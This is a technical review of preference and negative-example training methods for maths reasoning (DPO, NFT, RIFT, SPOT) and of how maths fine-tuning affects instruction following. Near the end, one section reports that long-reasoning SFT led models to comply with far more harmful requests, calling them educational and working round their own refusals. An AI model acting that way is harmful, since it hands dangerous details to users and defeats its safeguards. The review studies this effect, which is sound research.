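Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) compares whole responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to train models on human preferences without reinforcement learning. Each example has a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻. For mathematics, these can be a right and a wrong solution. The loss is

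$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The implicit reward *r* measures how much more likely a response has become since then, scaled by β. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two rewards into a number between 0 and 1.

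The loss depends only on that difference. In the made-up example below, β is 0.1 and both responses start with a log-probability of −10.

| | Log-probability of right response | Log-probability of wrong response | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −10 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −12 | −20 | 0.37 |
| Only the right one rises | −2 | −10 | 0.37 |

In the second row, the rewards are −0.2 and −1.0. Their difference is 0.8, so the loss is −log σ(0.8), or 0.37. The right response has become about seven times less likely, yet the loss has dropped by almost half. In the third row, the chance of writing the right response has risen from 0.005% to 13.5%, and the loss is exactly the same.

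### When the right response becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2024) calls this fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". The paper describes it as benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. It can be catastrophic even when the model trains on a single prompt with one-word responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on test examples as well as training examples.

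Displacement is a particular problem in mathematics for two reasons. Few of the possible responses to a problem are correct, so the displaced probability is likely to go to wrong ones. Right and wrong solutions also tend to share much of their text, and several studies reviewed in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses. The same review lists four papers in which DPO tended to worsen performance in mathematics or reasoning.

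The usual remedy is to add the NLL loss for the right response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(y^+)$$

In the example, the drop from −10 to −12 adds 2α to the NLL term and lowers the DPO term by 0.32, so it raises the total loss when α exceeds 0.16. With a smaller α, the drop still lowers the total loss, but raising the right response to −2 lowers it much more. The NLL term thus gives different losses to two outcomes that have the same DPO loss.

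Pang, Yuan and colleagues used this combination in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). In each round, the model wrote several solutions to every training problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that did not. They trained the model on these pairs, then repeated the process with the new model. This worked better than SFT or standard DPO, and they describe the NLL term as crucial. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DPO teaches a model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, while NLL teaches it to write the right ones.

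Later work supports adding an SFT term to DPO but doesn't establish how much DPO needs it. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a run with the term showed little displacement, but the paper had no run without it for comparison. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model, which reduced displacement while performing about as well as DPO on standard tests. The paper proves that its condition on the distance measure is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests.

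### Negative-aware Fine-Tuning

Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) present in *NFT*, needs no pairs. The model samples 16 answers to each question, and a program marks them right or wrong. Let *q* be the share that are right. The old model's distribution is then a mixture of two others:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}=q\,\pi^{+}+(1-q)\,\pi^{-}$$

Here π⁺ is the distribution of its right answers and π⁻ that of its wrong ones. SFT on the model's own right answers trains a new model πθ to match π⁺ and throws the wrong answers away. NFT puts πθ in the place of π⁺ and solves for the other part:

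$$\pi_\theta^{-}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}-q\,\pi_\theta}{1-q}$$

This "implicit negative policy" is only a formula, so it requires no second network. Training raises the probability that the policy assigns to wrong answers, which is possible only if πθ assigns them a lower probability.

In the quadratic equation example, the model went wrong with probability 0.2, so *q* is 0.8. The implicit policy initially gives the wrong solution a probability of (0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2)/0.2, or 0.2. If the real model's probability of the wrong solution falls to 0.1, the implicit probability rises to 0.6. If the real model's probability falls to zero, the implicit probability reaches 1 and the loss on the wrong solution can fall no further. A loss that simply minimises the log-probability of wrong answers can keep falling without limit.

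Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on the wrong answers alone leads to π⁺, which is also the target of SFT on the right answers. In theory, then, the wrong answers help only by adding information when samples are limited.

NFT is also close to RL. While the model is still the version that wrote the answers, NFT's gradient matches GRPO's, given a suitable weight for each question. With a weight of 1 − *q*, every right answer gets an upward push of 1 − *q* and every wrong one a downward push of *q*. If 4 of 16 answers are right, *q* is 0.25 and the pushes are 0.75 up and 0.25 down, the same as subtracting the group's average reward. A different weight reproduces the original GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation. The methods differ once the model has changed. GRPO drops tokens whose probability has moved too far in the intended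 direction, while NFT reduces their influence gradually. NFT is derived as a supervised method, but like RL it needs fresh rollouts and a program to check the answers.

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 maths questions and averaged their accuracy over six tests. DAPO is an improved form of GRPO.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
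| SFT on own right answers | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT and DAPO perform equally well. Right answers alone account for 83% of NFT's gain on the smaller model and 78% on the larger one, so wrong answers contribute at most about a fifth. Their contribution may be smaller still, because NFT also gave more weight to hard questions and the SFT baseline did not. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues found that this weighting improved results. They also found that penalizing wrong answers more heavily lowered accuracy.

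The proof treats each answer as a unit, but the implementation applies the formula token by token, as DFT does with its own weights. Training therefore pushes down the probability of every token in a wrong answer, including the tokens in its correct steps.

### RIFT

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the simpler idea of multiplying each response's log-probability by a reward, positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. But with negative rewards, the loss has no lower limit. By the logit calculation used earlier, the downward push on a wrong token approaches full strength as the token's probability approaches zero, so training keeps pushing down tokens the model has already stopped writing.

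RIFT keeps the logarithm for right answers but replaces it with the probability itself for wrong ones. The right answers have a reward of 1 and the wrong ones a constant reward of −0.2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIFT}}=-\sum_{\text{right}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+0.2\sum_{\text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The penalty now shrinks as a wrong answer becomes less likely. As written, however, it depends on the probability of the whole answer, so it is close to zero even before training begins. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the penalty's gradient shrinks by the same factor. DFT had the same problem when Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses. Unless the software applies the penalty token by token, wrong answers have almost no influence on training.

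In the main experiment, each model wrote eight answers to 3,000 problems from MATH. The scores are averages over seven maths tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.5 |
| SFT, reference solutions | 24.3 | 28.4 | 33.4 |
| SFT, own right answers | 25.6 | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| DPO | 31.0 | 40.7 | 41.6 |
| RIFT | 37.0 | 48.7 | 44.3 |

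RIFT also beat SFT on the models' own right answers by 1.8 to 3.9 points when the problems came from NuminaMath. But Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for that SFT baseline and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for RIFT, along with different training software. Limozin and colleagues found that differences like these can weaken an SFT baseline. The natural control is RIFT with the negative reward set to zero, but the closest published test compares rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 on the 1.5B model. These gave averages of 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.6. Liu and colleagues take the similar averages as a sign of robustness, but they would also be expected if the wrong answers hardly mattered.

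The DPO baseline is also handicapped. Liu and colleagues paired each of the model's answers with the dataset's reference solution and marked the model's answer as preferred whenever it was right. About two thirds of the 1.5B model's answers were right, so in most pairs DPO was lowering the probability of a correct reference solution.

RIFT uses less memory than DPO because it needs no reference model. Training the 1.5B model took 20 gigabytes with RIFT and 43 with DPO.

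Liu and colleagues report IFEval only for a separate experiment on general preference data. Llama-3.2-3B scored 12.2 before training, 18.3 after DPO and 18.6 after RIFT. The difference between the two methods is one or two prompts, and the experiment does not show how training on maths with RIFT affects instruction following.

### SPOT

*Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) describes SPOT, a method that creates right answers by repairing wrong ones. Lin and Han collected maths problems that Qwen3-8B had answered incorrectly and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, to change only the faulty steps in Qwen's answers and keep Qwen's style. They discarded repairs that still ended in a wrong answer or contained more than 60% new text.

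One problem is to count the rectangles that have their corners on a 4 × 4 grid of dots and their sides parallel to the grid. Qwen correctly identified four rows and four columns, but then counted the ways to choose two lines out of five, which gave 10 × 10 = 100. The repaired solution reaches the right answer, 6 × 6 = 36.

A wrong answer and its repaired version are very similar, and studies of displacement warn that DPO on such pairs can make the right answer less likely too. SFT on the repaired answers has the opposite problem. Because the two solutions share an opening, training on the right one also makes the wrong one more likely, as Lin and Han observed in their runs. DPO avoids this because the gradients from the two solutions cancel over the shared opening, so the update acts where the solutions diverge. But DPO then mostly lowered the probability of the wrong answers, and the probability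 of the right ones stopped rising.

SPOT keeps DPO's implicit reward and gives each response its own term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPOT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-\delta\big)-\log\sigma\big(\delta-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

The number δ is a running average of the rewards, which keeps the training signal from fading too soon. In the earlier case, where the log-probabilities had fallen to −12 and −20, DPO would push the right response up and the wrong one down with equal strength, 0.31 each. With δ set to zero, the separate terms push the right response up with a strength of 0.55 and the wrong one down with 0.27, which counteracts displacement but does not rule it out.

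The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with maths averaged over six tests. Runs used about 4,000 examples unless marked.

| Training text | Loss | Maths | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| Gemini's own solutions | NLL | 41.0 | 79.6 |
| Gemini's own solutions (2,000) | SPOT | 44.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen's own right solutions | NLL | 47.3 | 81.5 |
| Repaired solutions | NLL | 50.5 | 80.0 |
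| Repaired solutions | DFT | 48.8 | 79.5 |
| Repaired solutions | Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 83.7 |
| Repaired solutions | DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| Repaired solutions (2,000) | SPOT | 49.0 | 84.1 |
| Repaired solutions | SPOT | 52.1 | 84.8 |

The maths scores depend mainly on the training text. With 2,000 examples, training on repaired solutions instead of Gemini's own added 9.5 points under NLL and 4.9 under SPOT. The IFEval scores depend mainly on the loss, since NLL and DFT lowered them on every kind of text, while DPO and SPOT raised them slightly on repaired solutions.

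Reward-SFT uses only the first term of the SPOT loss, without δ, and does not train on wrong answers. Its IFEval score still did not fall, so wrong answers do not seem to be what protects instruction following. Lin and Han attribute this protection to the implicit reward, which limits how far each example can move the model. For example, if the log-probability of each token in a 400-token solution rises by 0.1, the log-probability of the whole solution rises by 40 and the reward by 4. The strength of the update then drops from 0.5 to 0.018, so further training on that example has little effect.

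A smaller learning rate could have a similar effect, and SPOT's learning rate was a fifth of the one used for the NLL runs on all three kinds of solution. Lin and Han tuned the baselines' settings, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate. The standard deviations they report for some IFEval runs are small, at 0.3 to 0.6 points, but these cover only repeated sampling from one trained model and not variation between training runs.

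Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost more on IFEval. Its score fell from 73.6 to 62.1 after SFT on Gemini's solutions and to 68.6 after SFT on repaired ones, but only to 73.2 after SPOT. SPOT raised the model's maths average by just 2.1 points.

Adding an NLL term to DPO helped little here, although Pang and colleagues found it crucial. Qwen3-8B averaged 36.7 on AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23 with the combined loss, compared with 35.9 before training and 34.6 with DPO alone, and its IFEval score was 81.5. The combined-loss model was probably trained on 2,000 pairs, because the SPOT scores listed beside it come from the 2,000-pair run. The NLL term may bring back some of the forgetting that DPO avoids.

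Lin and Han's headline result is an average gain of 6.2 points over nine tests. Nearly half of it comes from Connect4, a test on board positions from the game, where the score rose from 10.9 to 36.0. Reward-SFT reached 35.2 on the same test even though its maths score fell, so the gain there has little to do with better mathematics.

SPOT was also a useful starting point for RL. The average score on AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23 reached 47.5 with GRPO alone and 54.7 with SPOT followed by GRPO. The IFEval scores were 81.2 and 82.1 respectively, both slightly below the untrained model's.

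### Wrong solutions as targets for imitation

All these methods make wrong answers less likely. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, instead used wrong answers as ordinary SFT targets. Qwen3-8B wrote chains of thought for maths problems. The researchers trained one copy of each student model on about 3,600 chains that reached the right answer and another on the same number that reached a wrong one. The maths columns average scores on four tests, and the general columns average scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard.

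| Student | Maths, right chains | Maths, wrong chains | General, right chains | General, wrong chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Training on wrong chains worked about as well as training on right ones for maths, and far better on the general tests. Tian and colleagues argue that this is because wrong chains contain more kinds of reasoning, which slows overfitting and makes the student explore more at test time. The student's next-token predictions were indeed less certain after training on wrong chains.

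However, many of the "wrong" chains may have been right. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in the 3,660 maths chains, and it attributed 2,599 of them (71%) to faults in the evaluation, where either the reference answer was wrong or the program had misread a correct answer. It classified only 195 as logical errors and 27 as calculation errors.

The gap on the general tests also looks more like a problem with the right chains than a benefit of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.1 on MMLU after training on wrong maths chains and 73.4 after training on correct solutions to MMLU questions. Maths problems are unlikely to have taught it that much general knowledge, so about 73 is probably what the model can score when it answers in a usable form. After training on right maths chains, it scored 61.0. One possible reason is that these chains all ended in answers the checking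 program could read, mostly numbers and formulas, while MMLU asks for a letter. Measuring the share of unreadable answers would test this.

A second experiment used chains for MMLU questions, where Gemini attributed the error to the evaluation in only 23% of cases and to a logical mistake in 47%. The wrong chains had a much smaller advantage on unfamiliar tasks, averaging 2.0 points on maths and 1.4 on planning and medical questions. On the general tests, which were now close to the training data, the right chains were better by 2.3 to 5.0 points for the Qwen models.

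Yang, Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025). They trained one student model on right solutions and another on wrong ones, using the same 19,000 prompts for both and long solutions from the reasoning model R1. The student trained on wrong solutions scored 31.67 points higher on AIME24 than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct but trailed the student trained on right solutions by 5% to 10% across the tests. Wrong solutions are therefore useful training targets, though right ones are better when the test resembles the training data.

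### Which parts of an error to push down

A wrong final answer often follows from one bad step. In an example from Tian and colleagues' training data, a graph shows the distance a car has travelled. Its vertical axis has a label every two grid lines, at 40, 80, 120 and 160 miles. The model reads each grid line as 40 miles, which doubles the distance. It then subtracts, adds and divides correctly, and checks its total a second way, but gets 64 miles per hour instead of 32. Training a model to imitate this solution teaches mostly sound habits, whereas lowering the probability of every token in it would weaken those habits along with the misreading.

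Sampling many answers to the same question partly offsets the penalty on correct steps in wrong answers, because those steps also occur in right answers. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right, so that each right answer adds 0.5 to the training weight on its steps and each wrong one subtracts 0.5. A step that appears in all 16 gets a net weight of 0. A step in six right answers and two wrong ones gets +2, and one in a single right answer and five wrong ones gets −2. The estimate is rough with so few samples, and it fails completely when every answer is wrong, which is why NFT skips such questions. A repaired solution can supply the missing contrast if a stronger model is available to write it.

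It also matters which model produced the wrong responses. Tian and colleagues took wrong chains from a reasoning model and used them to train students that had not yet learned to reason at length, so even a failed attempt contained something new to imitate. In the SFT experiments by Hou and colleagues, the wrong rollouts that did no harm also came from a more capable model, the student's own RL-trained version. NFT and RIFT use the student's own failures. Imitating those would only reinforce what the model already does, so they are mainly useful as examples of what to avoid.

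Contrastive training also depends more on the checker. If Gemini's classification is right, a contrastive loss on the maths chains would have lowered the probability of up to 2,599 correct solutions that were marked wrong because of bad reference answers or parsing failures. The same labelling mistakes would not have affected SFT on all the chains.

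## What maths training does to instruction following

In the SPOT experiments, SFT on a few thousand maths solutions lowered the IFEval scores of two instruction-tuned models by 1.5 to 11.5 points. Other studies of maths training report losses of more than 25 points, and some report gains. The result depends on how long training lasts, what kind of solution the model imitates, and whether the scoring program counts the model's reasoning as part of its answer.

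### A survey and a controlled test

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and compared them with the models they started from. The twelve tests fall into three groups: maths, other reasoning such as coding and science, and tasks that need little reasoning. The last group contains IFEval, CoQA (questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time) and HaluEval (spotting false statements). In their main comparison, all nine models trained with SFT did worse on this last group than their starting models, while five of the six trained with RL did better. Some of the IFEval scores were:

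| Trained model | Starting model | Training | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 80.0 | 41.4 |
| S1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 79.1 | 52.8 |
| LIMO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 79.1 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Reasoning | Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | SFT | 81.8 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | SFT | 32.2 | 46.3 |
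| SimpleRL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, base | RL | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| SimpleRL-14B | Qwen2.5-14B, base | RL | 57.2 | 63.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B, base | RL | 83.8 | 59.8 |

Most of the SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all the RL models started from base models, which were usually worse at following instructions and so had less to lose. The one SFT model in the table that started from a base model improved at following instructions. DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 24 points under RL, but its starting score was higher than the instruction-tuned version's, which is suspicious for a base model.

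LIMO and S1.1 have the same starting model and similar amounts of training data, so the number of examples cannot explain the 23-point gap between them. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the totals as 817 examples for LIMO and 1,000 for S1.1. It also reports that a last stage of training on hundreds of thousands of maths examples can leave a model unable to understand other kinds of instruction, so the paper's maths SFT runs included an equal amount of general conversation.

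To compare the training methods fairly, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions with its thinking mode either on or off. Thinking mode produces a long chain of thought before the answer. They kept only solutions with correct answers and trained for one and a half epochs (passes through the data). For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

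They summarise the results in a Transferability Index. For a group of tests *g*, they average the relative change on each test *b* and divide by the same average for the maths tests:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{s_b^{\text{after}}-s_b^{\text{before}}}{s_b^{\text{before}}},\qquad \text{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{maths}}}$$

Here *s* is a score and |B_g| is the number of tests in the group. A positive index means the other group improved along with maths.

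| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | Maths average | IFEval | Index for the low-reasoning group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 69.2 | – |
| SFT, thinking on | 49.8 | 42.3 | −41.2 |
| SFT, thinking off | 32.3 | 41.4 | −250.2 |
| RL | 53.8 | 70.0 | +29.3 |

Scores on the four low-reasoning tests fell by an average of 65% for the model with an index of −41 and 45% for the model with an index of −250, which was trained with thinking off. The second model has the more negative index because the index divides the change in these scores by the gain in maths scores, which averaged 157% for the first model and only 18% for the second. Dividing by the same small gain gives the second model an index of +741 on the other reasoning tests.

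Low starting scores also distort the index. The CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2 under RL, a relative gain of 182%, and this test alone accounts for almost nine tenths of RL's positive result. Without it, the index would be about +5. The IFEval scores are easier to interpret. RL left the score unchanged, while both kinds of SFT cut it by about 27 points.

### Reasoning text in the score

Part of that loss may come from the way Huan and colleagues scored IFEval. They also tested the official instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, which scored 90.5 with thinking off and 42.9 with thinking on. Senthil Kumar tested the same model on the same measure but removed the reasoning before scoring, and got 82.7 with thinking off and 82.1 with it on. The 42.9 is most likely low because the scoring program treated the reasoning as part of the answer, though Huan and colleagues do not say whether they removed it.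 A single comma in thousands of words of reasoning would then break a ban on commas, even if the answer contained none.

The same doubt applies to the score of 42.3 after SFT with thinking on, and to the low scores of most of the SFT models in the survey. A user who sees only the final answer would not notice these violations. The score of 41.4 for the model trained with thinking off is harder to dismiss, because its training solutions contained no separate reasoning.

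### Dip and recovery

Another reason for the low scores, according to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, is that training stopped too early. The researchers trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 maths problems with long chains of thought generated by Qwen3-32B, all with correct answers. They removed the reasoning before scoring IFEval. After one epoch, the score fell from 64.2 to 54.3, much as in the earlier study. With one-fifth of the learning rate, it fell to 40.5.

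They then trained the model for eight epochs, or 640 updates, and tested it along the way. The figures are means over three seeds, except those for the starting model.

| Updates | MATH-500 | IFEval | Tokens per IFEval response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 45.4 | 14,000 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 61.7 | 6,900 |
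| 320 | 94.9 | 65.9 | 4,200 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

The researchers call this pattern "dip and recovery". In the one run they use for most comparisons, the final IFEval score was 68.9. The training examples included no instructions of the kind IFEval tests, so the model regained and slightly improved its instruction following by practising mathematics.

The response lengths suggest that the dip occurred because many responses probably never reached a final answer. At the lowest point, after 20 updates, the average response to an IFEval prompt was 28,300 tokens long, and the limit was 32,768, so most responses must have come close to the limit. The scoring program discards everything before the marker that ends the reasoning, so when that marker is missing it would treat the unfinished reasoning as the answer.

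The researchers think this happens because a model first learns to imitate the length and phrasing of long reasoning, and only later learns to use it. On one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates reached an equation it could not solve, repeatedly noticed it was stuck, and ran out of space. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found it by comparing two methods, and corrected it. The smallest model they tried, Qwen3-1.7B, seems never to have got past the first stage. Even at the end of training, it could repeat "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times without reaching a conclusion.

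To find out whether the model needed more updates or more repetition, they compared three schedules, all with 640 updates:

| Problems | Batch size | Epochs | AIME24 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0 | 59.8 |

The last two rows use the same total number of examples, but training on 2,500 solutions eight times worked better on both tests than training on 20,000 once. The schedule in the first row combines repetition with variety, and only it raised IFEval above its starting score, but it also processes eight times as many examples as the others. More training eventually does harm. Scores fell again, including in maths, with twice as many epochs, double the learning rate and no reduction in that rate over time.

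Stopping early can explain only some of the drop that Huan and colleagues measured. Their SFT run lasted about 138 updates and processed about 70,000 examples. After the same number of updates or examples, the model in the longer experiment had already recovered to about 60 or more on IFEval, rather than 42. For the model trained with thinking on, scoring the reasoning text is the most likely source of the remaining difference.

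### Which solutions the model imitates

The same researchers also varied the training text. One dataset kept only the final solution from each Qwen3-32B response and dropped the chain of thought. Another used NuminaMath's ordinary written solutions to the same problems. A third replaced the maths problems with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, again with long chains of thought from Qwen3-32B. The table shows MATH-500 and IFEval scores after eight epochs.

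| Training data | Qwen3-14B: maths | Qwen3-14B: IFEval | Qwen3-8B: maths | Qwen3-8B: IFEval | InternLM2.5-20B: maths | InternLM2.5-20B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 64.2 | 76.8 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 51.1 |
| Verified, long reasoning | 95.1 | 68.9 | 90.1 | 56.6 | 80.3 | 46.9 |
| Verified, final solution only | 82.4 | 71.7 | 77.4 | 63.7 | 57.9 | 52.6 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 52.8 | 72.5 | 37.8 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
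| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 61.3 | 87.6 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 39.6 |

Training on NuminaMath's solutions lowered both scores on every model, with IFEval falling by 11 to 17 points. Training on verified final solutions to the same problems, with the same loss and number of updates, raised IFEval on every model, so the objective alone cannot explain the damage to instruction following. Many of the comparisons between SFT and its reweighted versions also take their training data from NuminaMath, which means they used text that makes SFT look bad.

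The paper attributes the difference to quality, since NuminaMath's solutions are often short and can skip steps. But the two sets also differ in who wrote them. Qwen3-32B is an instruction-tuned relative of the Qwen base models, so its solutions are closer to what those models would write and have the tidy layout of a chat assistant's answers. Both traits could help a base model on IFEval, where Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 3,700 tokens per response before training, far more than most prompts call for. This would also fit InternLM's smaller gain of 1.5 points, compared with 7.5 and 8.9 for the Qwen models, since InternLM comes from another developer.

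The two studies contradict each other here. Both trained Qwen3-14B-Base on correct Qwen3-32B solutions without long reasoning, but the IFEval score fell to 41.4 in one and rose to 71.7 in the other. The second run had more than four times as many updates, and its solutions were summaries of a longer chain of thought. In testing, Huan and colleagues always took the most likely token, which can leave a model stuck repeating itself, whereas the other group sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

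How well instruction following recovers under long reasoning also depends on the model. InternLM gained 27 points on MATH-500 but ended 4 points down on IFEval. IBM's base model Granite-4.1-8B rose from 74.5 to 92.9 in maths, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 26.5 and recovered only to 42.3. Granite's maths and coding scores fit the paper's description of it as a clear case of dip and recovery, but its instruction following does not. On IFEval, Gemma3-27B finished 2 points up and Qwen3-1.7B 1 point down. Qwen3-14B, the model in the main experiment, had the largest IFEval gain of any model trained on this dataset for which the paper gives full results.

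Training with GRPO instead of SFT on the same problems made little difference to instruction following. Two versions of GRPO scored 65.9 and 69.7 on IFEval, and SFT scored 68.9. But GRPO reached at most 19.7 on AIME24, while Huan and colleagues got 55.7 from the same base model with fewer updates, so these were weak RL runs.

### More answers to harmful requests

Training on long reasoning also made the models comply with more harmful requests, an effect IFEval does not measure. The researchers gave the models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training, 23.3% after SFT on the final solutions alone, and 53.7% after SFT on the same solutions with their chains of thought. The other two models showed the same pattern.

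The trained model often began with a warning, wrote in its reasoning that the request was for educational purposes, and then supplied the harmful details. A program that searches for such phrases flagged 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after SFT on final solutions and 67.3% after SFT with long reasoning. These figures probably exaggerate the change, because longer reasoning gives the program more text to search. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to keep looking for a way round any obstacle, including its tendency to refuse. If so, the habit that helps it with hard maths problems also makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

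### Constraints attached to maths problems

IFEval's prompts have little to do with maths, so a model trained on maths might do badly on them just because they are unfamiliar. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removed this difficulty by attaching constraints to maths problems. Its test, MathIF, has 420 prompts with one to three constraints each, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 50.7% of the prompts.

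They then trained four Qwen2.5 base models on maths. For SFT, they used about 18,000 correct solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. One version of RL added a small bonus for marking where the reasoning starts and ends. The table shows the percentage of MathIF prompts on which each model met every constraint, and its average accuracy on maths tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: constraints | Qwen2.5-7B: maths | Qwen2.5-1.5B: constraints | Qwen2.5-1.5B: maths |
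|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 23.1 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6 | 32.8 | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| RL | 10.5 | 28.4 | 9.5 | 14.6 |
| RL with format bonus | 14.5 | 24.8 | 11.0 | 11.2 |

Neither SFT nor RL improved constraint following, except that the 1.5B model gained four prompts under RL with the format bonus. Qwen2.5-7B had the clearest loss, falling from 67 successful prompts to 33 after SFT and 44 after RL. The other three models each changed by fewer than a dozen prompts, but they had little room to fall because they met all the constraints in at most a tenth of the prompts before training. RL reduced Qwen2.5-7B's instruction following less than SFT did, whereas in the test by Huan and colleagues RL left instruction following unchanged.

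Fu and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes a model lose track of constraints by putting more text between them and the answer. Their models did follow fewer constraints when they reasoned for longer. This is weak evidence by itself, because harder problems lead to longer reasoning and may also leave the model less able to follow constraints.

Fu and colleagues continued RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and gave no reward to responses over a set length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the number of successful prompts rose from 72 to 80, and average maths accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, successful prompts fell to 60 and maths accuracy rose to 39.8%.

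In the other, they left the model unchanged and repeated the constraint at the end of its reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints in 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%. Since the weights had not changed, the model must have been able to follow many of the constraints it had been breaking. However, its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Smaller models lost more accuracy. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained about one point in the share of individual constraints it met, while its accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

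### Where thinking helps

Senthil Kumar's comparison of Qwen3 models with thinking on and off also keeps the weights fixed. The overall change was small, but thinking had opposite effects on different types of instruction. Across the five Qwen3 models, it raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on five of IFEval's 25 instruction types, which he calls planning constraints. These include word counts, letter counts and a required number of placeholders. It lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points on nine others, which he calls precision constraints. These include all lowercase, no commas and an exact closing phrase, where one wrong character is enough to fail.

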